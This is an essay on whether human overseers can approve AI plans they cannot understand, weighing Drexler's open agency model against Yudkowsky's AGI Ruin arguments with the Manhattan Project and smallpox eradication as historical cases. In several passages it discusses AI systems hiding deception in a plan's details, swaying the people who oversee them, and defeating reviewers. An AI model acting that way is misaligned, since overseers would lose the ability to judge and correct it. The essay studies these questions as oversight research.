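# World-changing projects whose overseers understood the plan, and what they show about AI

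## What do these projects prove, according to those who cite them?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems may one day propose plans for changing the world that no person can understand. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep such systems from causing harm, disagree about whether people will ever have to approve such a plan. One argument that they won't have to is that people have already carried out enormous projects whose overseers understood the plan, so they can hold AI to the same standard. An overseer here is a person or body with the authority to approve, fund, change or stop a project, as distinct from those who plan it and carry it out. A plan is legible if its overseers can understand its aim and why its steps are expected to achieve it.

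The evidence comes from four projects. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *James Hershberg's Interview* (2017), the historian James Hershberg defines the Manhattan Project as the American effort, in cooperation with the British, to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. The Manhattan Engineering District, the organisation behind the codename, began in the late summer of 1942, and the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. The smallpox campaign sent health workers across the world to end a disease that had afflicted people for millennia. The world was officially free of it by 1980, according to an opinion piece in The New Dawn.

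The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Countries used it to switch to substitutes, and every member of the United Nations eventually ratified it. The nuclear nonproliferation regime combines the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which states promise to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether they comply.

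People who cite these projects in debates about AI are mostly arguing for something other than the value of overseers understanding the plan. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes an international body to oversee artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. It cites the Montreal Protocol to show that the whole world can switch to a safer technology, and the Manhattan Project to show that an army can keep a secret among roughly 130,000 people. The point about secrecy is doubtful. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of this literature, notes that Ord documented in 2022 how Soviet spies undermined the project's security. The review also draws the political lesson that a transformative technology can briefly make ambitious proposals viable, even if most of them fail. *Toward a Global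 Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) counts the NPT and the IAEA among the strongest precedents for binding AI rules backed by inspection. For smallpox, the closest equivalent is newspaper commentary such as SHINE's *Against-all-odds success of smallpox eradication offers model to save Earth*, which presents the campaign as a model for other global problems.

None of this addresses whether overseers understood what they approved. A short search (two web queries and one of research preprints) found nobody who uses all four projects to argue that people do not have to approve AI plans they cannot understand. The argument combines several authors' work, and its claim about plans comes from someone who uses other examples.

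### The open agency model

Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (2023) contrasts two pictures of advanced AI. In the older one, a single agent has its own goals, makes plans that may be impossible to interpret and in effect secret, and acts on them, perhaps against human opposition. People may get only one chance to set its goals.

Drexler proposed splitting up the work. People give a goal and limits, such as a budget, to several generative models, which produce varied outputs on request. The models return different plans. Other models, independent of the planners, criticise and compare the plans, and people use these reviews to choose among them, rejecting most. Separate agents, each with a bounded task, then carry out the chosen plan in small increments while monitors report on the results, so that people can revise the plan along the way.

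The legibility comes from having one system write the plan and another act on it, because a description of the plan must then exist outside the system that wrote it. People may be able to read that description too, "with caveats", as Drexler puts it, and he considers a poorly explained plan a good candidate for rejection. The caveats matter a good deal, since a person may not be able to follow a description that a machine can execute.

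Drexler's premise is that people have always divided up large undertakings, with some proposing plans, others reviewing them, others choosing among them and others carrying them out. His examples are building a factory, deploying a communication system and developing a drug, which all require many skills, a long time and people who answer to one another. He thinks combining these roles in one opaque process would have serious drawbacks and would only seem simpler. The four historical projects also fit this description, at least in broad outline.

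Drexler's model does not require weak AI, because it describes roles, any of which an arbitrarily capable system could in principle fill. It also does not depend on his early 2023 observation that large language models are not agents that seek goals. Speed may be a problem, however. One reader replied that a process involving people could be too slow to defeat a hostile AI, and Drexler concedes that making catastrophic goals impossible to achieve may take a degree of human coordination that is hard to get.

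### *AGI Ruin* and the pivotal act

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out much of the opposing case in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone.

In item 6 he argues that building one safe AI is not enough, because somebody else will soon build an unsafe one (he expects the necessary chips and algorithms to keep spreading). He says whoever builds AGI first must therefore use it to perform a "pivotal act", a single large action that stops anyone from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI systems. He uses it to show roughly how much power a pivotal act requires, and says he does not advocate it. A pivotal act would end the acute risk period, the time when some actor could cause a global catastrophe with advanced AI and nothing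 reliably prevents it.

In item 7, he denies that any weak pivotal act exists. He thinks an AI too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to stop every other AI project on Earth. People cannot stop those projects unaided because their opponents are about as strong as they are, so they would have to turn to a system that can work out what they could not.

Item 30 applies the same reasoning to checking an AGI's output. Any pivotal act that people cannot carry out today will rely on things the AI has figured out and people have not. At the very least, the AI will have learned that a certain sequence of actions leads to the world people want. People therefore cannot work out all the results of those actions themselves. Yudkowsky concludes that no output of an AGI is both checkable by humans and able to save the world. Elsewhere in the essay, he gives the example of someone from the thirteenth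 century who sees the complete design of an air conditioner and still does not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine uses physical regularities they have never heard of.

### The argument from history

Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument from the four projects runs like this:

1. Each of the four projects changed the world on a very large scale.
2. The overseers who approved each project understood its plan.
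3. So a plan can change the world and still be legible.
4. Ending the acute risk period takes nothing different in kind from what these projects took.
5. So some legible plan would end it, and overseers can refuse every AI plan they cannot follow without giving up that goal.

Lines 1 to 3 amount to an existence proof. One true case would be enough to refute the belief that no transformative plan is legible, even if the other three turned out to be false. This matters because parts of premise 2 are doubtful. According to the Stimson Center's *80 Years with the Bomb*, Harry Truman knew nothing about the Manhattan Project until he became president in April 1945.

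Yudkowsky's claim is narrower, though. In item 30 he says that for any plan that would end the acute risk period, *if people cannot carry it out now*, they cannot check it. People carried out all four historical projects themselves, without AGI, so none of them can be a counterexample, nor could any other project that people carried out themselves. The cases can make premise 4 somewhat more believable, because they suggest that very large problems tend to be solved by ordinary plans. That is an induction from four successes, and it is the weakest step in the argument.

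Yudkowsky is talking about what humanity knows, but history is stronger evidence if one considers what a project's overseers know. They are a handful of politicians or officials, and a physicist's plan may be nearly as opaque to them as an AI's plan would be to everyone. The historical record can show how they coped with planners who knew more than they did. The comparison is limited, though, because those overseers could at least look for another physicist.

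### What it takes to understand a plan

Premise 2 also depends on what "understood" means. Take a city council voting on a new bridge.

| Level of understanding | What the overseer grasps | The council's case |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | What the project is to achieve | Ambulances should reach the far bank in five minutes instead of twenty |
| Route | Why the steps should achieve it | The only crossing today is four miles upstream, and a bridge at this spot removes the detour |
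| Detail | Whether each step is sound | The foundations will hold in this riverbed and the steel will bear the load |
| Consequences | What follows from success | Rents rise on the far bank, the ferry closes, and lorries start using the old town as a short cut |

Councillors can usually understand a plan's aim and route. For the detail they rely on a delegated check, which is a judgement from experts who did not write the plan, such as an outside engineer who goes over the load calculations. They can only guess roughly at the consequences.

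A legible plan, as defined above, is one whose aim and route the overseers can follow. In item 30, Yudkowsky has a much higher standard in mind, that people can fully understand the effects of an action sequence before anyone executes it. No council has ever met that standard for a bridge. The two sides therefore disagree partly about which level of understanding matters, but that doesn't make their views compatible, because Yudkowsky has reasons for requiring the higher level. An AI might be trying to deceive its overseers, which a bridge engineer normally isn't, and it would hide the deception in the details. He also believes the world gets only one try at a dangerous level of AI, whereas a town survives a bad bridge.

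*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022), which collects unattributed comments from eight researchers at the AI company DeepMind, includes a position in between. One researcher mostly agreed that people cannot judge an AI's output by evaluating its consequences directly, but suggested that they might be able to judge it by evaluating the reasoning behind it. The council does roughly this when it cannot evaluate the consequences.

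### What AI could supply to a legible plan

The best logical reply to item 30 is that Yudkowsky conflates two kinds of inability. People leave some things undone because nobody knows how to do them, and others because they lack the labour, the money, a piece of science or the agreement of everyone involved, even though they know how. An AI's plan has to rest on knowledge people lack only if missing know-how was what stopped them. For example, people can fully understand a plan to visit every large data centre on Earth once a week, but they lack the inspectors and the permission to enter.

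Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gives a reason in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) to think that people could understand many of an AI's plans. He finds it quite unclear that AI systems will understand many things people do not. They might know roughly what people know, or somewhat less, and owe their advantage to speed. Such a system would mostly produce plans that people could have written given a few more decades. He also calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided. AI could shorten the dangerous period by advancing research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and by demonstrating the risk convincingly, and no single step would have to be decisive.

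The DeepMind alignment team listed item 6 among the claims they disagreed with most. They accepted that the acute risk period has to end, but objected to the assumption that a few actors must end it with one discrete, unilateral action. One of the eight researchers thought that "an understandable human-timescale strategy is probably enough". This is about as close as anyone comes to stating premise 4 outright, but it is a single sentence, and nobody there explains what the strategy would be.

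Andrew Critch, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), tried to be more specific. He imagined a far more secure internet with a network of devices that disable, by electromagnetic pulse, any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. Several states and companies would each build a part, so that no one institution imposed the whole thing. Yudkowsky answered in the comments. Who would control the emitters, how would they monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused? Things sound less scary when they are vague, he wrote, and nobody can tell whether Critch's proposal is less scary until he makes it less vague. This seems right. Readers could follow the aim of Critch's example easily enough, but he had left most of the route blank. (Critch had said that the example needed many more details, and that his subject was how such an outcome might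 come about.)

A plan that its overseers fully understand can also be too weak. A commenter proposed destroying every semiconductor factory on Earth, as a plan that a person of average intelligence could think of. Yudkowsky replied that a generation later the factories would be rebuilt, or better algorithms would make the old chips sufficient.

Some of the four shortages are easier for AI to fill than others. Labour is the easiest, and money mostly buys labour. Science is harder, because a new result from an AI is something people did not already know. Sometimes they can test it before they understand it. The thirteenth-century observer could not explain the air conditioner but could feel the cold, and doctors have used drugs for years before anyone knew why they worked. Such tests require a small-scale trial, which may not be possible for an action meant to change the whole world at once.

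Agreement is harder still. One DeepMind respondent suggested using narrow AI, built for limited tasks, to help people cooperate. Yudkowsky dismisses the idea that using chatbots to improve public debate would stop a rival laboratory six months later. A further worry, which neither raises at this point, is that an AI would secure agreement by influencing the people who are supposed to oversee it.

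MIRI, Yudkowsky's own institute, has since adopted a plan that lacks only agreement. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI wrote that humanity might take on a "new megaproject" aimed at ending the acute risk period, and attributed its new optimism to the change in public and official opinion after ChatGPT. Under its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI aims to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, a goal anyone can understand. This does not contradict item 30, since no AGI wrote the plan, but it means that people on both sides now put some hope in a large project with a plan people can understand.

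### What evidence would decide between the two

The most direct way to refute item 30 would be to write down a plan that an AI could propose, that people cannot do at present, and that would end the acute risk period. A hostile reader would also have to be able to follow the plan's aim and route and check its details. Nobody produced such a plan in the exchanges above. This is some evidence for Yudkowsky's view, although people had written few detailed plans of any kind for this purpose by 2022.

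Much depends on whether checking is easier than inventing. Christiano says checking is much easier in virtually every domain of practical research and development. The two DeepMind researchers who commented on item 30 both disagreed with it, one of them for this reason. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* gives this belief as the best guess at what separates its author's expectations from Christiano's.

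An experiment could test part of this disagreement by giving reviewers plans they could not have written themselves, some with serious flaws planted in them, and measuring whether the share of flaws they catch stays steady as the planning system gets stronger. A steady rate would favour Drexler and Christiano, while a fall towards zero would favour Yudkowsky. If Yudkowsky is right that there is only one try, even a steady 95% might be too low. The experiment would probably overstate how well reviewers do, because a flaw planted by an experimenter is likely easier to find than one chosen by a capable deceiver.

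Results that AI systems have already produced are a second source of evidence. If experts can usually explain after some study why an AI's design or proof works, then AI is finding things that people could have found themselves, only sooner. A growing number of working results that nobody can explain would be much more like the air conditioner example.

The DeepMind team also listed the questions behind its own disagreements. One is whether AI systems will become useful for alignment and cooperation before or after they become capable of advanced deception. If they become useful first, overseers can for a time take an AI's explanation of its plan more or less at face value. If they become capable of advanced deception first, a plan that looks understandable may be the most dangerous kind, because people will approve it.

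## Did the overseers of the Manhattan Project understand its plan?

The argument from history holds only if the people who approved each project understood its plan. This is far from obvious for the Manhattan Project. President Franklin Roosevelt and the few officials who approved it were not physicists, and the physicists did not know whether the plan would work.

Most of the difficulty lay in making enough material for a bomb, which could use either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 is an isotope, or form, that makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium. It is chemically identical to the rest, so separating it takes enormous plants. Plutonium, which American scientists first isolated in early 1941, forms when uranium sits in a nuclear reactor (then called a "pile"), and chemists can extract it far more easily.

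### What the approvers had in front of them

A British report did the most to convince Washington that a bomb was feasible. In July 1941 a draft reached Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed wartime research for Roosevelt. According to *The MAUD Report*, part of the Department of Energy's official history, the British scientists expected a bomb small enough for existing aircraft in about two years. They wanted to separate the uranium by gaseous diffusion, and they dismissed plutonium and three other separation methods. The group, the MAUD Committee (1941), put a general statement of methods, effects and costs in one part of the report and the technical evidence in another, so an official could follow the plan and leave the detail to scientists. Much of the report's influence came from Bush's and Roosevelt's high regard for the scientists involved.

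On 9 October 1941 Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, he discussed cost and duration and stressed how uncertain everything was. Roosevelt told him to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, and to come back before starting production. Roosevelt could not judge the physics, so it was sensible to approve only an investigation.

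Bush had also asked a committee of American scientists under the physicist Arthur Compton to check the British conclusions. Earlier that year, Compton had written in *Report of the Uranium Committee* that the next experiments might show that a vigorous effort was unjustified. By 6 November, the committee's report for the National Academy of Sciences (1941) considered a uranium bomb "as sure as any untried prediction" could be. The committee expected bombs within three or four years if the country made every possible effort. It estimated that the separation plant would cost $50 million to $100 million and everything else about $30 million, but called these estimates very rough. Its highest estimate of the uranium needed for one bomb was fifty times its lowest.

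Bush forwarded the report to Roosevelt on 27 November 1941. Roosevelt replied on 19 January 1942, after the United States had entered the war, with a handwritten note that began "V. B. OK" and advised Bush to keep the report in his own safe.

The next exchange was almost as short. On 9 March, Bush (1942), in *Bush’s Letter to Roosevelt*, reported that the bomb now looked more powerful and production more certain than he had believed, though the work remained "exceedingly difficult". He had no indication of how far the enemy had got, and he expected to select the most promising methods by the summer. An appendix listed 26 contracts totalling about $2.6 million. Roosevelt (1942), in *Roosevelt's Memo to Bush*, replied two days later in four sentences. He wanted the work pushed, with due regard to time, and agreed to hand it to the War Department if Bush was certain it could keep the work absolutely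 secret.

The selection Bush had promised did not happen. In May he asked James Conant, the president of Harvard and his closest colleague on the project, to meet the scientists in charge and make recommendations on every approach, regardless of cost. They found no method clearly ahead, according to the Department of Energy's *Difficult Choices*, and on 23 May they recommended pursuing them all as fast as possible. Conant counted five methods. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* lists four, three for separating uranium and one for making plutonium, and Conant was probably counting two kinds of reactor separately. Decades later, in an interview published by Voices of the Manhattan Project, he insisted that the panel, not he, had made the recommendation.

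In September the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, and the Army Chief of Staff, George Marshall, met Bush, Conant and others and put a Military Policy Committee in general charge. Bush chaired it, and Brigadier General Leslie Groves, an army engineer, ran the work. On 5 October Groves asked scientists in Chicago how accurate their estimate was of the material needed for each bomb, expecting an answer like 25 or 50%. They thought it was right within a factor of ten. In his memoir, quoted in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011), Groves compares himself to a caterer who must prepare for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests. Even so, on 12 November the committee cancelled one method, the centrifuge, and decided to take the others to full scale without building pilot plants first, as Atomic Archive recounts.

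Groves wanted one more check before the president's final approval, so on 18 November he appointed Warren K. Lewis of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and three men from the chemical company DuPont to review the whole project as manufacturers. They spent two weeks travelling between New York, Chicago and Berkeley, and concluded that gaseous diffusion had the best overall chance and that reactors, despite many uncertainties, might be quickest. They did not think the electromagnetic method, which separates isotopes with magnets, could produce militarily useful amounts as it stood, and recommended only a small plant to make samples for measurement. Conant disagreed, and according to the Department of Energy's *Final Approval to Build the Bomb*, he and the committee settled on a plant of intermediate size. Groves overrode the committee's wish for a pilot reactor plant before full-scale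 production.

The overseers delegated this check, and it was less independent than it sounds. Lewis had signed the Academy committee's report a year earlier, and Groves told DuPont to start designing and building the reactors before the review reached the president. He gave that instruction the day before physicists in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction.

Bush then put everything into the Military Policy Committee's *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942), which went to Wallace, Stimson and Marshall on 15 December. They approved it, and Roosevelt followed on 28 December. The report is candid, and most of it can be understood without physics. Bush gave the cost as "of the order of $400,000,000" and warned that nobody could estimate the amount even approximately. (The Department of Energy's historians put the sum Roosevelt approved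 at $500 million.) The scientists now thought each bomb needed two and a half to three times as much material as they had estimated in June. Bush had hoped to narrow the methods to one or two by then, but still had three. He thought the chance of regular production was extremely small before June 1944, somewhat better before January 1945, and good by the middle of 1945.

He also asked the government to insure the contractors. The approvers signed even though his reasons included a very slight chance that the reactor work would destroy all life over a large area of unknown size.

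The Department of Energy's historians conclude that no single decision created the project, and that by December 1942 Roosevelt's approval was almost inevitable. This makes it harder to assess how well he understood the plan, because he never had to judge a complete one and each small approval made the next harder to refuse.

### Why build several plants for one bomb?

Conant thought all the methods looked equally promising but would take different lengths of time. In a letter to Bush he warned that dropping some of them might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". In 1959 the economist Richard Nelson used the project as his example when he analysed parallel research for the RAND Corporation. Lenfle summarises Nelson as saying that trying several approaches at once makes sense when people know too little to choose with confidence and have no time to try them one after another,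 but that with more time they should do more research first.

As a made-up example, suppose five routes to the material each have a 30% chance of working, and the success of one doesn't affect the odds of the others. The chance that all five fail is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the chance that at least one works is about 83%. Each added route helps less than the one before. Two routes give a 51% chance, three give 66% and four give 76%, so the fifth adds only seven points. RAND's researchers likewise concluded that the value of additional routes falls quickly after three or four.

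An overseer who knows no physics can follow this reasoning and see why a project can be a good bet even when its steps will probably fail.

The real routes were not independent, however. They all led to a kind of bomb that nobody had ever exploded. The physicists put the chance that uranium-235 would explode at 95% or better, and said they could be surer only once they had enough of it for a bomb. They were less sure about plutonium. Every route also needed uranium ore and drew on the same wartime supply of steel, equipment and engineers. Bush warned that unless the project got the highest priority for these, delays might make it useless for the war.

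A shared risk of this kind limits how much it helps to pursue several routes. Suppose there is a 20% chance that no bomb will work, whatever the material. If each route still has a 30% chance overall, it must have a 37.5% chance if bombs can work. The chance that at least one of the five succeeds is then 0.8 × (1 − 0.625⁵), or about 72%, and adding more routes could not raise it above 80%.

The routes could also help one another. Lewis's committee thought the small electromagnetic plant was worth building even if it never made enough for a weapon, because its samples would let physicists take measurements that mattered to the whole project.

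The arithmetic also assumes that a failed route does no harm beyond wasting money, and this assumption matters more for AI. If each of five routes carried a 5% chance of causing a disaster, running all five would raise the chance of at least one disaster to about 23%. Yudkowsky worries about this kind of failure in advanced AI. Running unsafe plans in parallel adds to the risk, so overseers who approve several AI plans at once would need some reason to think that each can fail harmlessly.

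### How the plan changed

The planners were better at predicting when the bomb would be ready than how they would make it.

| Forecast | First bombs expected | Favoured ways of making the material |
|---|---|---|
| British scientists, July 1941 | About mid-1943 | Gaseous diffusion |
| American scientists, November 1941 | Late 1944 to late 1945 | Centrifuge and diffusion |
| Military Policy Committee, December 1942 | A good chance by mid-1945 | Gaseous diffusion and reactors, with a smaller electromagnetic plant |
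| What happened | July 1945 | Reactors, and three separation methods used in sequence |

The centrifuge fell furthest out of favor. The Nuclear Museum recounts that the Academy committee had called it "definitely adequate", but less than a year later Conant told Bush it was the "weakest horse". Its supporters fought on bitterly after the cancellation, and they were right about its potential. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, describes how small teams built working centrifuges after the war that were about fifty times as efficient as the other approaches. He thinks the wartime engineers committed too early to a basic design. Conant also doubted the plutonium work and suspected its backers of being interested in nuclear power, but that work produced one of the two kinds of bomb that the United States used in 1945. If overseers had asked Conant to pick a single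 route, he might well have picked a slower one.

By the spring of 1944 both remaining methods for separating uranium were in trouble. In June Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, suggested thermal diffusion. The British had dismissed it in 1941, but the Navy had kept working on it. It could not fully enrich uranium, so Oppenheimer proposed using it as a first stage to feed the other plants. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build the plant. Lenfle argues that the project's leaders had until then treated the methods as competitors. Now they used them in sequence, and by April 1945 they had confirmed the best order.

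In April 1944 Los Alamos received its first plutonium from a reactor, which behaved differently from the tiny samples that physicists had studied before. By July Groves and Oppenheimer knew that the weapon they had planned for plutonium would never work. Within two weeks Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around a different plutonium weapon, which a small group had been studying as a backup. Some people doubted that it was possible, and it remained so uncertain that Groves reluctantly agreed to a costly full test, which succeeded on 16 July 1945.

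Roosevelt had approved a programme to make material in several ways and turn it into a bomb. He had not specified a weapon design, so that description was still accurate after the crisis. A more detailed plan would have been wrong by 1944. This somewhat favours understanding a plan's general route over its details, although a description can also stay accurate because it is vague.

The project cost about $2 billion, five times Bush's estimate of December 1942 and at least fifteen times the total of the Academy committee's estimates. The bombing of Hiroshima came three years and nine months after that committee reported, within the three to four years it had forecast. The spending had saved time, as Groves intended. According to Ord, the uranium process cost about three times as much as the plutonium process, and the United States finished its first bomb of each kind within three days of the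 other. In hindsight, either process alone would have been enough, but nobody could have known that in 1942.

Sylvain Lenfle and Christoph Loch, who study project management, think that later managers drew the wrong lesson from the Manhattan Project. The standard method today starts with a clear definition of what to build, then proceeds in phases with a decision at the end of each. Lenfle and Loch argue in *Lost Roots* that the large American projects of the 1940s and 1950s instead began with missions beyond what anyone could then do, and succeeded by running trials in parallel, selecting the best and revising them as people learned more. Lenfle's account of 1944 differs slightly, because the project's leaders combined methods and added one as well as choosing among them.

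The record of dropped and revived methods supports this reading. If it is right, the overseers approved something closer to a search than a plan. The project is still an existence proof, but it shows that people can change the world by following a procedure that a few laymen understand, even when no one knows which steps will work. Drexler's model, with its competing proposals and small, revisable steps, resembles this procedure, and Groves could not have met Yudkowsky's standard either.

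### Who did not know

Very few people understood the search. From late 1941, a Top Policy Group of Bush, Conant, Wallace, Stimson and Marshall was responsible for broad policy. Bush and Conant were also running the project, so the premise that overseers understood the plan depends on whether Roosevelt, Wallace, Stimson and Marshall did.

Congress was also an overseer, because it controlled spending, but the project's leaders told few of its members about the work. In *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (2013), the historian Alex Wellerstein quotes Bush telling Roosevelt that defending the budget before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy". Roosevelt paid for the early work from discretionary funds. When members of Congress noticed the spending and tried to audit it, officials turned them away. Later, the leaders told a small group of politicians about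 the project so that they would approve further spending and keep the others quiet.

In February 1945 Albert Engel, a Republican representative from Michigan, wrote to Stimson to complain. He had heard that Conant and other scientists had sold the president on "breaking down the atom", and that a barrel of the product would keep Berlin burning for a year. He found this far-fetched, and threatened to attack the project's budget and air the rumours in public unless someone told him what was going on. Stimson refused, and Engel eventually gave way. Wellerstein explains in *Documents from Restricted Data* that the leaders had reason to fear Congress, because it could have cut the project's money or forced a public debate, while the Germans probably could not have stopped the project even if they had learned about it.

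The Manhattan Project employed nearly one in a thousand Americans at its peak, and most of its workers did not know what they were making. They were not overseers, so their ignorance does not bear directly on the argument, but it meant that very few people were in a position to object.

Truman had tried to investigate the project as a senator. By the time he became president and learned what it was, it had spent most of its money and was three months from its test. He had less time to understand the bomb than any other overseer, although he had the most authority over what to do with it. The files he inherited were also incomplete. After Roosevelt's death, American officials had no authenticated copy of the agreement about the bomb that he had signed with Winston Churchill in September 1944. Stimson had to ask the British for one, according to the editors of the agreement's text.

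### How much did the approvers understand?

The aim was clear enough to the four men outside the project who approved it. They wanted a bomb soon, and before Germany if possible. Wellerstein argues that the purpose drifted, with little discussion, from deterring a German bomb to using an American one against Japan. The target clearly changed, but the idea of using the bomb was present early. In the December 1942 report, Bush wrote that one powerful bomb, with more to follow, might readily end the war if the enemy were already wavering. Wallace, Stimson and Marshall signed that report, so they approved the project knowing that its planners were thinking of using the bomb.

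The overseers could also understand how the project planned to make a bomb. The December report laid out the three methods, the reasons for keeping all of them, the likely dates and the main ways to fail. It is unclear whether Roosevelt read it closely, because his written replies are too short to prove it and he sent the papers back to Bush. The best evidence that he understood the plan is that in October 1941 he gave Bush limited permission and asked for the right information before going further.

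None of the four could check the detail, and none tried to. They left it to the scientists and engineers, including the question of whether a bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. The planners lacked much of the detail too, and no expert could have told Stimson in 1942 which plants would work. This case therefore differs from one in which the overseer is merely less expert than the planner.

The overseers understood the project's consequences least well, even though Bush warned them in December 1942. He told them that atomic energy might be a turning point in the technical history of civilisation, that controlling the supply of ore would probably not control it, and that it raised questions of international relations "of the greatest gravity". He added that he would not act on those questions without definite instructions, and the committee recommended that the president give instructions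 at the appropriate time.

In a July 1944 memorandum, the physicist Niels Bohr argued against continued secrecy and for openness between nations. He met Roosevelt and Churchill but persuaded neither. In September, in *The Roosevelt-Churchill “Tube Alloys” Deal* (1944), they rejected the suggestion of telling the world about the work in order to bring it under international control, and called for enquiries into Bohr's activities. ("Tube alloys" was the codename for the work.) Stimson did not appoint a committee on post-war questions until May 1945, and Wellerstein finds that it gave the international questions only the vaguest consideration.

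As a result, he writes, American officials based postwar policy on the false beliefs that there was a single atomic secret and that the United States could keep its monopoly for a long time. Soviet spies were already deep inside the project, and the first American proposal for international control, the Baruch Plan of 1946, failed. Windows on Theory's *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (2023) adds that secrecy probably sped up the arms race, because advocates of an all-out hydrogen bomb programme could point to inflated estimates of what the Soviets had.

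Only a handful of people, therefore, could understand the Manhattan Project's plan. The project is weak support for approving AI plans on the same terms, because its approvers understood how to get a bomb but had not worked out what having one would lead to, which is where Yudkowsky says the danger is.

### Calls for an AI Manhattan Project

The US Department of Energy, which publishes the official history of the bomb, has used social media to call for a "new Manhattan Project" to win the race for AI supremacy. The Common Dreams opinion piece *No, We Don’t Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* argues that the original is a warning about what happens when states conscript science and rivalry replaces open inquiry.

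Wellerstein raised a more basic objection in 2013, when people were demanding Manhattan Projects for cancer, solar power and cybersecurity. He thinks the phrase has come to mean little more than a lot of government money, whereas secrecy affected every part of the original project. Well-connected scientists and administrators lobbied for the atomic bomb in private. Nobody campaigned for it in public, and the project's security officers would have visited anyone who did. Secrecy hid the project's rising cost and changing purpose, and it limited wartime policymaking to fewer than a dozen people. He would accept another such project only in response to a threat comparable to the feared Nazi bomb.

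If supporters of an AI project want the Manhattan Project's money and urgency without its secrecy, the evidence from 1942 is less relevant to whether their project could work. Groves could build plants on little laboratory data and spend five times the estimate partly because so few people were entitled to ask him why. In *Has Megaproject management lost its way*, Lenfle and Loch similarly qualify their own argument, accepting that some successes of the 1940s and 1950s might not be repeatable with the same methods, because huge projects then served national priorities and had fewer interested parties to satisfy. An open AI project would have to explain its failed trials to Congress while they were happening, which Bush and Groves never had to do.

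## Did smallpox eradication follow the plan that governments approved?

Unlike Bush and Groves, the people who ran the smallpox campaign had to account for it in public every year. They answered to the World Health Assembly, where delegates from member governments set the policy and budget of the World Health Organization (WHO). Most delegates came from health ministries, so they knew far more about disease than Roosevelt and Stimson knew about physics.

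Smallpox was a viral disease that began with fever and then covered the skin in pus-filled blisters. It scarred or blinded many survivors. Doctors had no cure, but a vaccine had existed since the 1790s, and by the 1950s the disease persisted mainly in Asia, Africa and South America. As late as 1967, it killed an estimated two million people a year, according to an article in Bunk.

Frank Fenner and four colleagues wrote the WHO's official history, *Smallpox and Its Eradication* (1988). Two of them, D. A. Henderson and Isao Arita, had run the programme from Geneva, so the fullest record of the campaign was written partly by people who led it.

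### What the Assembly voted for

The World Health Assembly first considered eradicating smallpox in 1953, and by 1955 it had rejected the idea as unrealistic. Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, revived it in 1958. According to *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966*, a chapter of the official history, he pointed out that the Soviet Union had stopped the disease by compulsory vaccination, and he thought the world could do the same within ten years. His report also recommended the Leicester system, an English method of finding cases quickly and isolating the patients, but the Soviet draft resolution left it out.

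In 1959 the delegates voted unanimously for eradication. *Re-assessing the Foundations* (Bhattacharya and Campani, 2020) dates the announcement to 1958 and describes a majority vote. The plan was for each affected country to vaccinate or revaccinate 80% of its people within four to five years. The operative part of the resolution set no deadline and did not mention reporting cases or containing outbreaks. WHO staff estimated the cost at about $98 million, or ten cents a person. The WHO's smallpox budget for 1960 was about $190,000, and no delegate remarked on the difference.

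For the next seven years the WHO focused mostly on malaria, and for much of that time it had one medical officer and a secretary working full-time on smallpox. Soviet delegates complained almost every year, and by 1965 one was calling malaria the WHO's favourite daughter and smallpox its foster child.

The Assembly finally asked for a proper plan, and Henderson, then an epidemiologist at the US Communicable Disease Center (CDC), helped Arita and two other WHO officials write it. They kept mass vaccination and added surveillance. Clinics would report every week whether they had seen smallpox, and staff would investigate the cases, trace their source and vaccinate people nearby. Under the plan's new test of success, a country's programme had failed as long as smallpox kept spreading there, however many people it had vaccinated. They expected the work to cost $180 million over ten years, including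 $48.5 million from international sources.

In May 1966 the delegates voted on the money before they had finished discussing the plan. France proposed a budget with about $1 million for smallpox in the first year, and the United States proposed $1.4 million, but neither proposal won the necessary two-thirds of the vote. The full request of $2.4 million then passed by 60 votes to 26. That was two more votes than it needed, and the narrowest margin for any budget in the WHO's history. Marcolino Candau, the Director-General who had submitted the request, did not believe that eradication was possible, and many delegates privately shared his doubts.

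The resulting Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme began in January 1967.

### Why vaccinate 80%?

A disease dies out if each case infects fewer than one other person on average. Epidemiologists use R0 for the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. If a share p of the population is immune and everyone mixes evenly, each case infects an average of R0 × (1 − p) people, because the others it would have infected are immune. The disease therefore dies out when p is greater than 1 − 1/R0.

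If R0 is 5, the threshold is 1 − 1/5, or 80%. At exactly 80%, each case still infects one other person, so the number of cases stays constant.

According to *The Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1967-1980*, another chapter of the official history, the planners chose 80% because they thought a well-run campaign could achieve it, and the figure had no epidemiological basis. They did not get it from this formula, but the formula is still useful for seeing what could go wrong.

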